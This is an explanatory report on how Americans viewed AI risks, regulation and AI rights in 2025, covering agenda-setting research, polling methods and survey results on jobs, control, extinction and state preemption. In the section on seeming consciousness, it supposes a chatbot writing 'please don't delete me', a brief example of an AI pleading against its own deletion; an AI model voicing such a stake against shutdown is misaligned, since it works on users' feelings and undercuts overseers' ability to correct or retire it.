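# Public opinion and media coverage of AI risks and AI rights in the United States in 2025

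## The events and ideas needed to read the evidence

Artificial intelligence (AI) became an everyday product for Americans after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, and by 2025 it was regularly in the news. Reporters covered lawsuits over chatbots and teenage suicide, job cuts, data centers' electricity use, and researchers' fears that people might lose control of the technology. Fewer stories were about whether AI systems could have feelings or rights. Pollsters asked the public about most of these topics, and legislators wrote bills on them. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), a June survey of 5,023 adults, found that half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021.

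Together, these facts may mean that the news frightened people and that frightened people demanded regulation. That explanation combines several claims, and any one of them could be false while the rest are true.

### Four links from news to policy

For news coverage to produce regulation by way of public opinion, four things have to happen:

1. Coverage reaches people.
2. It changes what they worry about.
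3. Their worry changes which policies they favor.
4. Officials respond to what the public favors.

In the Pew survey, 95% of adults said they had heard at least a little about AI (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025). Among adults under 30, 62% had heard or read a lot, compared with 32% of those 65 and older. People also hear about AI from coworkers and advertisements, and from using it, so these figures are an upper limit on the share who heard about it from the news.

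It is harder to show that coverage changes what people worry about, because one event can produce both the story and the worry. A layoff at a large local employer, for example, makes the newspaper and also frightens neighbors who don't read it. To get around this problem, researchers for *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* recruited 48 mostly small outlets and had groups of them publish articles on approved subjects on randomly chosen dates. Over the week, Twitter discussion of the broad policy area rose by about 62.7% of a normal day's volume, or 13,166 extra posts. Because the dates were random, outside events are unlikely to explain the increase. But people can post about a subject without worrying about it. Anand, King and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with one major outlet and described the influence as limited in the title of their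 paper, *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*.

Worry also does not determine which policy a person wants. Someone alarmed about teenagers using chatbots might favor an age limit or a right to sue, or might want no new law because they trust Congress even less than they trust the chatbot company. A poll that finds widespread worry and widespread support for regulation therefore does not show that one caused the other.

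Research on whether officials respond to media coverage is older, and its results conflict. *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power* (Walgrave and Van Aelst, 2006) compared 19 studies of how the media affect politicians' priorities outside election campaigns. Almost half found a strong effect, and four found hardly any. Much of the disagreement came from differences in what the researchers counted as a response. The studies that found strong effects all measured what Walgrave and Van Aelst call symbolic agendas, such as a president's speeches and press briefings. Studies of legislation and spending found much less influence. By that standard, a Senate hearing about chatbots is weaker evidence of media influence than a statute would be.

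News coverage can also influence politicians without changing public opinion. Politicians often lack polling on an issue and treat the news as a stand-in for public opinion, according to Van Aelst (2014), in *Media, political agendas and public policy*. They also tend to believe that the news sways voters, and they act on that belief whether or not it is true. A law that follows a wave of news stories is therefore weak evidence about the two middle links. Officials also influence coverage, because journalists depend on them as sources, and Van Aelst notes that both groups may be reacting to the same outside event.

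### Agenda-setting, framing and salience

Agenda-setting is the influence of news media on which issues people think are important. The classic study is McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also coded the political news in the nine newspapers, magazines and broadcasts that supplied most of the town's campaign information. The correlation between the emphasis in major news items and the voters' priorities was 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match. This fitted the political scientist Bernard Cohen's remark that the press seldom succeeds in telling people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

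McCombs and Shaw wrote that their correlations were consistent with agenda-setting but did not prove it. The correlation compares voters as a group with the media as a group, so it cannot show that the people who read most about an issue were the ones who came to care about it. The study's tables also list only five main issues, and a correlation over so few points easily comes out high.

A frame is the angle of a story: what the problem is, who caused it and what to do about it. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, adds a moral judgment to that list, and notes that a given text may contain only some of these elements. Take an invented case in which a hospital chain replaces 300 billing clerks with software. One editor writes:

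> Hospital chain fires 300 clerks and gives their work to AI

Another writes:

> 300 hospital clerks need new skills as AI takes over billing

Both headlines are accurate and neither mentions regulation, but they suggest different remedies. The first presents the problem as a mass firing caused by the employer, which points toward rules for employers. The second presents the problem as a shortage of skills and the technology's arrival as largely outside anyone's control, so retraining seems the obvious remedy.

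Wording can change people's choices, including their answers to poll questions. Entman describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When subjects read that one program would save 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble. When other subjects read that 400 people would die under the same program, 22% chose it. In another of Entman's examples, a majority of the public supported the rights of people with AIDS when the survey question stressed civil liberties, and supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. He also warns that a frame in a text may not influence readers, who bring their own beliefs to it.

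Researchers have applied both ideas to AI. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied online articles from January 2022 to October 2024, before the year this report covers. Right-leaning US outlets gave most attention to malicious uses of AI, and left-leaning ones to its economic and environmental harms. If coverage does shape worry, conservative and liberal readers may have had different risks in mind when they worried about AI.

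Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, regardless of which side they take. (Entman uses the word for how noticeable a piece of information is to an audience.) Gallup (2025) measures something close to it with the open-ended question "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" A person can tell another pollster that AI needs strict rules but not mention AI to Gallup, and an official who ignores that person's view of AI probably runs little risk of losing their vote.

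### How to read a poll

A probability panel is a group of survey respondents recruited by random sampling, usually of home addresses. Pew Research Center, for example, mails a letter and a small incentive to households drawn at random from a Postal Service list, and selects the adult in each household with the next birthday. An opt-in panel consists of people who volunteered, often through an online advertisement or a website that offers rewards for taking surveys. Pollsters weight the answers from both kinds of panel, counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample resembles the population in age, education and other traits. Weighting can correct the share of young people in a sample, but the young people who volunteered may still think differently from those who did not.

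Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared results from three samples of each kind with 28 benchmarks, mostly from high-quality government surveys and records. All six samples were given the same questionnaire in 2021. The probability panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. For adults under 30, on a slightly shorter list of benchmarks, the errors were 3.6 and 11.2 points.

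Much of the opt-in error seemed to come from what Pew calls "bogus respondents", who make little effort to answer truthfully and mostly say yes. In the opt-in samples, 8% of all adults and 15% of those under 30 answered yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the probability panels. This matters a good deal when polls measure unusual beliefs. If an opt-in poll finds that one young adult in ten thinks chatbots already have feelings, careless yes-answers could account for the whole result. Opt-in samples are more reliable in experiments that show different texts to randomly chosen halves of the sample, since careless respondents should be split about equally between the halves.

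Probability panels are also biased. Civically engaged people are more likely to join and stay in them, so all three in Pew's test overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points.

The margin of error describes the uncertainty that comes from interviewing a random sample instead of everyone. At the usual 95% confidence level the formula for a simple random sample is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

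where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. Suppose 50% of 1,000 respondents want stricter AI rules. Then p × (1 − p) is 0.25, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.00025. The square root of that is about 0.0158, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. The pollster would report a range from 46.9% to 53.1%. If many pollsters repeated the exercise with fresh samples, about 95 in 100 of their ranges would contain the true figure.

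A poll's margin of sampling error is largest for results near 50% and shrinks toward 0% and 100%. It is larger for subgroups. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from AAPOR, the American pollsters' professional association, gives 6.9 points for 200 respondents within a larger poll. A change between two separate polls is subject to the sampling error of both, so with 1,000 respondents in each and results near 50%, a shift of less than about 4.4 points could be sampling noise. Weighting also widens the margin. The simple formula, which ignores weighting, gives 1.4 points for Pew's 5,023 respondents, but Pew reports 1.6, and 4.2 for the 761 respondents under 30.

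The margin of error covers only sampling error. It leaves out the errors that arise when some people have no chance of selection, when many of those selected never answer, or when a question misleads those who do. In Pew's June survey, 88% of the sampled panel members responded, but the cumulative response rate, which also counts everyone who declined to join the panel or dropped out of it, was 3%. That does not make the results wrong, since weighting corrects for some of the loss, but the margin of error doesn't measure how well the correction worked. Pew's Courtney Kennedy writes in *Building Trust Through More Realistic Expectations* (2024) that the published margin is usually too small. She cites a review of 2020 election polls in which 55% missed by more than their stated margin, and a proposal by other researchers to double it. Polls about fear of AI can't be checked against a result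 as election polls can, because no official count exists of how many Americans fear it.

According to AAPOR, the margin of sampling error does not apply to opt-in polls. Some opt-in pollsters publish a "credibility interval" in the same plus-or-minus form, but it depends on assumptions that are hard to validate.

### Seeming conscious, sentience, moral status and legal personhood

With AI rights, a good sample does not help much if the question is muddled, and polls and headlines often merge four ideas.

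A chatbot seems conscious when a user gets the impression that someone is there, so the term describes the user's reaction. If a chatbot writes "please don't delete me", many people will be inclined to feel this, including people who know that the software learned from human writing.

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Whether a chatbot has this capacity doesn't depend on how it seems to people. A program may plead convincingly without feeling anything, and a patient with total paralysis may seem unconscious but still feel everything. Consciousness is slightly broader than sentience because it includes any experience, even one that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. There is no agreed test for either in a machine.

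An entity has moral status if its interests matter for their own sake. Someone who kicks a neighbor's dog wrongs the neighbor, and most of us would say they also wrong the dog. Many philosophers think sentience is enough for moral status. There is more disagreement about whether anything without sentience could have it.

Legal personhood means that the law recognizes something as having rights and duties. It does not depend on the ability to feel, since companies have it although nobody thinks they feel pain, and the law treats a pet mouse as property although it very probably does. A legislator could therefore propose or oppose personhood for AI systems only to settle who pays for damage, without any view on whether the systems have feelings. Similarly, a survey respondent who agrees that ChatGPT "seems conscious" has not said that it can suffer, that its suffering would matter, or that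 it should be able to own property.

"AI rights" here means the moral or legal standing of AI systems themselves. Headlines sometimes also use the term for people's rights against AI, such as a right to know why software rejected a loan application, but those are a separate subject.

### Timeline of 2025

- **January 21:** President Donald Trump announces Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on AI data centers.
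- **April 24:** Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, announces a research program on the possible welfare of AI systems.
- **May 28:** Axios publishes a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs.
- **July 1:** The Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.
- **August 26:** The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sue OpenAI.
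- **September 17:** Pew publishes the June survey by Kennedy and colleagues.
- **Late September:** An Ohio legislator introduces a bill to declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them legal personhood.
- **September 29:** California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signs SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks.
- **October 13:** Newsom signs SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support.
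- **October 22:** The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything.
- **December 11:** Trump signs an executive order that directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

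## What polls found about the risks and benefits of AI

Every year since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In its June 2025 survey, half were more concerned, 10% were more excited, and 38% felt both equally. The question measures which feeling is stronger but not how strong either one is, so a person with mild unease counts the same as a person who is terrified.

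Pew also asked respondents to rate AI's risks and benefits for society separately, and 57% rated the risks as high or very high, while 25% rated the benefits that way. Fifteen percent of adults rated both as high, so three in five of those who expected large benefits also expected large risks. Only 6% rated the risks as low, while 18% rated the benefits as low. The most common rating for benefits was medium, at 41%.

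### The rise in concern came before 2025

The results sheet for Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists every result for the balance question:

| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
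| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. It was flat in 2025, although Pew's headline comparison for that year, "up from 37% in 2021", is correct but easy to misread as a rise during 2025. The rise to 52% in 2026 is not evidence of a new increase, because chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 2.4 points between the 2025 and 2026 surveys.

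In 2021, Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave examples of what they do. It later changed the wording, but this probably made little difference, since the 2021 and 2022 results are almost the same and the jump came between two surveys with identical wording.

The jump in concern came in the first months after the release of ChatGPT, when more people were trying chatbots and reading about them. The trend can't show whether either of these contributed to the jump. Pew found that the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose from 33% in 2023 to 47% in 2025, while concern fell slightly, which suggests that hearing more about AI doesn't always make people more worried.

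### What people feared and hoped for

Pew asked the people who rated the risks as high to explain why in their own words, then sorted the answers into categories. The most common reason, given by 27%, was that AI would erode human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy or less able to think critically. Another 18% mentioned the difficulty of telling what is true, 17% mentioned whether people can control AI, and 11% mentioned crime and other malicious uses. An answer could fall into more than one category.

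Pew put the question only to the 57% of adults who saw high risks, so the 17% of them who worried about control amount to about one adult in ten. Not everyone in this group was thinking of a machine that escapes its makers. One man in his sixties, whom Pew quotes as an example, expected society to be too slow to regulate the technology.

Answers to multiple-choice questions followed the same pattern. More adults expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively (53%) than better at it (16%). The gap was wider for forming meaningful relationships (50% and 5%) and narrower for solving problems (38% and 29%). More respondents were extremely or very concerned about people losing the ability to do things for themselves (51%) than about people missing out because they were too reluctant to use AI (21%).

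Among the quarter of adults who saw high benefits from AI, 41% named efficiency, usually meaning less time spent on dull work, and 23% named expanding what people and technology can do, including faster medical progress. Most adults wanted AI to play at least a small role in technical tasks such as forecasting the weather (74%) and developing new medicines (66%), but 73% wanted it to play no role in advising people about their faith in God.

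Medicine was the main source of optimism in other polls too. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveyed a random sample of 1,562 adults by telephone in April. On medical advances, 59% thought AI would do more good than harm and 24% thought the reverse. On education, 54% expected more harm and 32% more good. On their own day-to-day lives, 44% expected more harm, 38% more good, and 18% gave no opinion.

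All three results were more negative in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March 2026 poll of 1,397 adults. The share expecting more harm than good rose to 64% for education and 55% for daily life. For health care, 45% expected more harm and 43% more good. The health care comparison is less reliable because Quinnipiac asked about "medical advances" in 2025 and "health care" in 2026. Someone could welcome AI's help in developing new drugs but not want it to handle insurance claims. But Pew's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) also found unease. In its June 2026 survey, 60% were uncomfortable with the use of AI for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable.

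The 11-point rise for daily life is too large to be sampling noise. Quinnipiac's stated margins of error were 2.5 points in 2025 and 3.3 in 2026, but only the 2026 margin accounts for weighting. With a similar adjustment, the 2025 margin would be about 3.1 points, and a change of more than 4.5 points between the two polls would be unlikely to occur by chance. Some of the rise may have come from people making up their minds, since the share with no opinion fell by 7 points.

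Answers to Pew's question about the balance of excitement and concern barely changed over roughly the same period. One likely reason is that Pew offers a middle answer and Quinnipiac doesn't. Someone who still feels both excited and concerned, but now expects AI to do somewhat more harm than good, may change their answer to Quinnipiac but not to Pew.

### The public and the experts

Pew's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025), published in April 2025, compares the two groups using surveys from the second half of 2024. In these surveys, 17% of adults and 56% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Among the public, 51% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15% of experts. Most experts (76%) expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public.

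The experts were 1,013 people living in the United States who had written papers for or presented at one or more of 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, and who confirmed that their work related to AI. The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research. There is no reliable count of AI experts to weight the answers against, so the results describe only the people who replied. The results also depend heavily on the share of men. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The overall figure was 56%, which implies that about three in four respondents were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%, still nearly three times the public's figure.

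Experts were about as worried as the public about people getting inaccurate information from AI (70% of experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned) and about biased decisions (55% of each). They were much less worried about job losses (25% against 56%) and about a loss of connection between people (37% against 57%), although more of them expected AI to reduce the number of truck drivers (62% against 33%). The survey can't show whether experts were less worried on some issues because they know more about AI or because they were defending their own field.

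By February 2026, the public had moved no closer to the experts' view. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 16% of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 40% expected a negative one. The earlier survey asked about the United States rather than "society", so its 17% is only roughly comparable with the 16% here.

### Why questions about single dangers produce higher numbers

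Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 4,446 adults from a probability panel in August 2025. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reported that 71% were concerned that AI would permanently put too many people out of work, and 67% said it would have unpredictable consequences that people ultimately could not control. In Quinnipiac University's April poll, 86% were concerned about political leaders using AI to spread fake or misleading information, and 83% were concerned that AI would weaken the youngest generation's ability to think for themselves.

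These figures are well above Pew's 50% but are consistent with it, because a respondent who is asked about one danger doesn't have to weigh it against anything. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and also destroy jobs can tell Ipsos they are concerned about jobs and tell Pew they are more excited than concerned. The 38% who told Pew they felt both equally are also concerned, by definition. Adding them to the 50% who were more concerned than excited gives 88%, about the same as the highest of the single-danger results.

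The reported percentages also depend on how pollsters combine answers. Quinnipiac's 86% combines 63% who were very concerned with 23% who were somewhat concerned. Answers to a question about politicians using AI to spread lies also reflect distrust of politicians, which many people would feel even if AI didn't exist.

The Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (EPIC) used both kinds of question in its 2025 poll. Most respondents (72%) were at least somewhat concerned about AI's environmental impact, and 41% were at least very concerned. But only about a third thought AI would do more to hurt the environment than to help it. A headline writer could use the 72% figure to report that most Americans fear for the environment, or the one-third figure to report that most don't expect AI to harm it on balance.

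Some respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults online in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. They found that 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed it would have valuable ones. At least 21% must have agreed with both. These respondents may have meant both answers, since a technology can surprise people in good and bad ways, but a majority for one statement doesn't imply a minority for its opposite.

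In the same survey, more people agreed that AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person (45.4%) than agreed it would make life worse (34.9%). This is one of the few 2025 results in which a broad question about AI got more hopeful answers than fearful ones. The mention of science may have brought medicine to mind.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five recent surveys with different wordings and found more negative than positive views of AI in each. The size of each group depended a good deal on the question. Offering a middle answer shrank the positive group the most, to only 9% in Pew's and Gallup's surveys.

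### Danger to the country and danger to oneself

People were less worried for themselves than for others. In Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll, 56% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 21% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. When Eom and colleagues asked directly about AI's risk to different groups, 48.6% put the risk to society in the top two of five categories, 34.7% did so for the average American, and 24.1% for themselves. Expected benefits varied little across the three, from 22.7% to 25.5%.

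These answers can't all be accurate, since society is made up of individuals, but they aren't simply irrational. A plumber may have good reason to think software won't replace plumbers soon, and may know about layoffs in other trades only from the news. Some harms, such as false information in an election, also affect the country without affecting any one person very visibly.

Worry about jobs overall and about one's own job had grown by March 2026, when a Quinnipiac University poll found that 70% of respondents expected AI to lead to fewer jobs and 30% of workers were concerned about their own. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 71% expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024.

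Pew surveyed 5,273 adults in October 2026 and found that the share expecting AI to harm the environment over the next 20 years had also risen sharply, with young adults driving the increase (Park, 2026, *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*). In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 65% of adults opposed an AI data center in their own community. Among these opponents, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use. Electricity bills are a household expense, so opposition to data centers is only partly a measure of environmental concern.

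### Extinction

Very few of the reasons people gave Pew resemble the scenario that worries some AI researchers most, in which advanced systems kill everyone. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an August poll of 1,128 adult citizens from an opt-in panel, respondents could choose up to three causes they thought most likely to bring about human extinction, and 16% chose robots or AI. More chose nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%).

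The 16% of Americans who chose AI did not necessarily expect it to cause extinction, because they could have chosen it while thinking extinction from any cause extremely unlikely. Someone who thinks AI quite dangerous could also have ranked it fourth and left it out. The 67% who told Ipsos that AI would have uncontrollable consequences agreed with a statement that is much easier to accept, because uncontrollable consequences need not kill anyone.

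Opt-in polls are prone to careless answers. In this one, 3% of respondents and 6% of those under 30 chose a zombie apocalypse, which gives a rough idea of how common such answers were. Some people may have chosen AI just as carelessly, but they are probably a small part of the 16% who chose it.

Republicans chose AI slightly more often than Democrats (18% and 12%), but the gap is small enough to be noise in groups of this size. The question format may also have produced it. Far more Democrats than Republicans chose climate change (56% and 12%), so Democrats more often had only two choices left for everything else.

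### Age, sex, party and income

Older people were more concerned than younger people in Pew's June 2025 survey, but the difference was shrinking. The August 2026 analysis by Pew Research Center gives the share who were more concerned than excited in each age group:

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and older |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
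| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. These changes roughly cancel out in the national figure, which stayed flat. The samples for single age groups are small, so a change of a few points in one year means little, but the rise among young adults has continued for two years.

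On some questions, young adults were already the most pessimistic in 2025. In Pew's June survey, 61% of those under 30 expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with 42% of those 65 and older. Older people more often said they weren't sure. Eom and colleagues found the same pattern for risks to society, where 57.4% of people aged 18 to 25 chose the top two categories, compared with 44.1% of those 65 and older. In Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll, 81% of Generation Z adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, the highest share of any generation.

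Women were more concerned than men about AI in every survey that reported the difference. In Pew's 2025 survey, 55% of women and 45% of men were more concerned than excited. Quinnipiac found in 2025 that 51% of women and 37% of men expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In 2026 those shares rose to 61% and 49%, so both groups became more negative while the gap stayed about the same.

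*Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI*, a Pew analysis of its June 2025 survey, reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, counting independents who lean toward a party. The near tie was new, as Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021. EPIC found a wider gap on AI's effect on the environment, with Democrats 13 points more concerned than Republicans, though this was the smallest partisan gap for any industry in its poll.

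The parties may have moved apart in 2026, with Democrats now more worried. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected AI to do harm in their daily lives rose from 46% to 52% among Republicans and from 50% to 59% among Democrats. The gap was larger for strong concern, with 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans very concerned about AI in March 2026. Quinnipiac did not report the same general question for 2025, so it is unclear how much of that gap is new.

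Income divided people more than age, sex or party did. In Quinnipiac's 2025 poll, 59% of people in households earning under $50,000 expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 30% in households earning over $200,000. In 2026, the figures were 60% and 41%. Most of the change came from wealthier people losing confidence, though a poll of this size includes few very high earners.

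### More use without less worry

People who use AI a lot are less worried about it. In Pew's June 2025 survey, 42% of those who interacted with AI several times a day or more were more concerned than excited, compared with 62% of those who interacted with it least. But overall concern did not really change between February 2024 and June 2025, even as the share interacting with AI several times a day or more rose from 22% to 31%. Use had grown further by early 2026. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, although Pew had asked the question somewhat differently in 2024. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share using AI to research topics of interest rose from 37% to 51% in a year.

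The simplest explanation is that enthusiasts adopted AI first. People who started later, perhaps because an employer or a school expected it, may have kept their doubts. If so, frequent users are less worried because people with fewer worries were more likely to take up AI, and using a chatbot doesn't reassure anyone very much. The youngest adults fit this explanation, since they are among the heaviest users and their concern has risen fastest. To test it, pollsters would have to survey the same people before and after they began using AI.

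People can also find a product useful but think it is bad for the country. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it, while 63% said AI was advancing too quickly. By October, according to Park, even more people were worried about the pace.

Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that attitudes in a long-running series of polls by Bentley University and Gallup had improved for two years before 2026. The share of adults who thought AI did more harm than good was 31% in 2025, rising to nearly 40% in 2026. Pew's balance question was flat over the earlier years, so it is uncertain whether public attitudes were becoming less negative before 2025 or were stable. The polls agree more about 2026, when Bentley and Gallup, Quinnipiac, and Pew's questions on jobs and the environment all found more pessimism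 than before.

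## What polls found about regulation and responsibility

In 2025 polls, most Americans said that they wanted rules for AI and would accept slower progress to have them. Much of the evidence comes from trade-off questions, which make respondents choose between two goods, such as safety rules and faster development. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a trade-off question that Gallup asked with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that works on American competitiveness in AI. Axios' *Americans to business* describes a similar Harris poll question about what companies should do. Fox News (2025) asked registered voters to choose between careful development and a lead over China.

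The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published October's call to prohibit superintelligence, commissioned a poll about AI systems more capable than any on sale at the time. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) defines "expert-level" AI as matching skilled professionals across many fields and "superhuman" AI as far exceeding the best people at nearly all mental work.

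The table compares these results with those of the August 2025 Ipsos poll and Pew's August 2024 survey. Text outside quotation marks is paraphrase.

| Source | Sponsor | Sample and date | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vigers and Lall | Gallup and SCSP | US adults, 2025 | Should the government keep "rules for AI safety and data security" even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI "as quickly as possible" even if that means fewer rules? | 80% keep rules, 9% develop quickly, 11% unsure |
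| Axios | Axios and Harris | US adults, 2025 | Should companies create AI slowly and get it right, even if breakthroughs come later, or quickly, even if they make mistakes? | 77% slowly, 23% quickly |
| Fox News | Fox News | 1,001 registered voters, December 12–15, 2025 | Should the top priority be "careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States" or "rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations"? | 80% careful, 19% rapid |
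| Ipsos | Reuters | 4,446 adults, August 13–18, 2025 | Should the government regulate AI to ensure public safety? To ensure economic stability? | 68% for safety, 61% for stability |
| McClain and colleagues | Pew | 5,410 adults, August 12–18, 2024 | Is the greater worry that the government will go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | About 60% not far enough |
| Bryson Gillette | Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults, September 29–October 5, 2025 | When, if ever, should superhuman AI be developed? | 30% never, 34% only once it is shown to be safe and controllable, 5% as quickly as possible |

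Among the AI experts Pew surveyed, 56% also worried more about too little regulation than too much. Older people were the most cautious in the Axios poll. Among baby boomers, 91% wanted companies to go slowly, compared with 74% of Generation Z and 63% of millennials.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that 73% of poll respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe.

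### Federal limits on state laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed this moratorium in July, but in November some Republicans wanted to put a similar provision in a defense bill. Groups on both sides commissioned polls about preemption (federal measures that block or override state laws), and the results look contradictory.

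Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, led a coalition against the moratorium and published *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI* (2025). The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that also criticized the moratorium, published *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* in June and *Poll* in November. TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, favored a national policy and published its results in *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025) and *National Tracking Poll* (2025).

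| Sponsor | Pollster | Sample and date | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common Sense Media | Echelon Insights | 1,022 voters, May 2025 | Support or oppose a budget provision that would stop states from regulating AI for ten years? | 59% oppose |
| Institute for Family Studies | YouGov | 763 people who voted in 2024, June 18, 2025 | For or against a federal law that "would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years"? | 55% oppose, 18% support, 27% not sure |
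| Institute for Family Studies | YouGov | Voters, November 2025 | Support or oppose adding to a military spending bill a provision "that would block states from regulating artificial intelligence"? | 57% oppose, 19% support, 24% unsure |
| TechNet | Morning Consult | 2,065 registered voters, June 3–4, 2025 | Prefer "a single national development policy around artificial intelligence" or "50 individual states mandating their own development policies"? | 71% national, 29% states |
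| TechNet | Morning Consult | 1,978 registered voters, November 22–24, 2025 | Prefer a single national AI development policy? | 75% yes |

A person could give both majority answers without contradiction. TechNet asked which arrangement people would prefer, while the other sponsors asked whether Congress should stop states from acting. Someone may want one good national law but not want Congress to block state laws before it exists. TechNet also didn't let people choose both levels of government, although 73% of voters told Echelon Insights that they wanted both to regulate AI. The Institute for Family Studies did not mention the cost to companies of following many different state laws.

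TechNet's June question had no "don't know" option either. Its agree-or-disagree statements did have one, and 17% to 23% of respondents chose it, so some of the 71% probably had no real opinion and picked the answer that sounded simpler.

Demand Progress, an advocacy group that campaigned against preemption, polled 2,257 likely voters on November 24 and 25. It found that 70% of Democratic voters wanted their party's leaders in Congress to oppose a preemption bill and 15% wanted them to support one. TechNet's November poll ended on the day this one began, so a change in public opinion can't explain the difference in their results.

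### Who should make and enforce the rules

Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* reports that 31% of adults trusted businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly in May 2025, up from 21% in 2023. Only 3% trusted them a lot, and 28% did not trust them at all. The 2025 survey, conducted with Bentley University, polled 3,007 adults. More people trusted businesses in general. In Bentley-Gallup's *Business in Society Survey* (2025), 43% trusted businesses to act in society's best interest, compared with 31% for the federal government and 50% for state and local governments.

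In Pew's August 2024 survey, 59% of adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. The doubts about government fit with the majority who feared that regulation would not go far enough, since people who expect weak rules have reason to doubt the government that writes them.

Vigers and Lall found that 97% of adults thought AI safety should be subject to rules. Asked who should write the rules, 54% chose the government and 53% chose companies working together, with some respondents choosing both. Only 16% wanted each company to write its own. Respondents agreed more about who should evaluate AI systems before release, with 72% choosing independent experts, 48% the government, and 37% each company.

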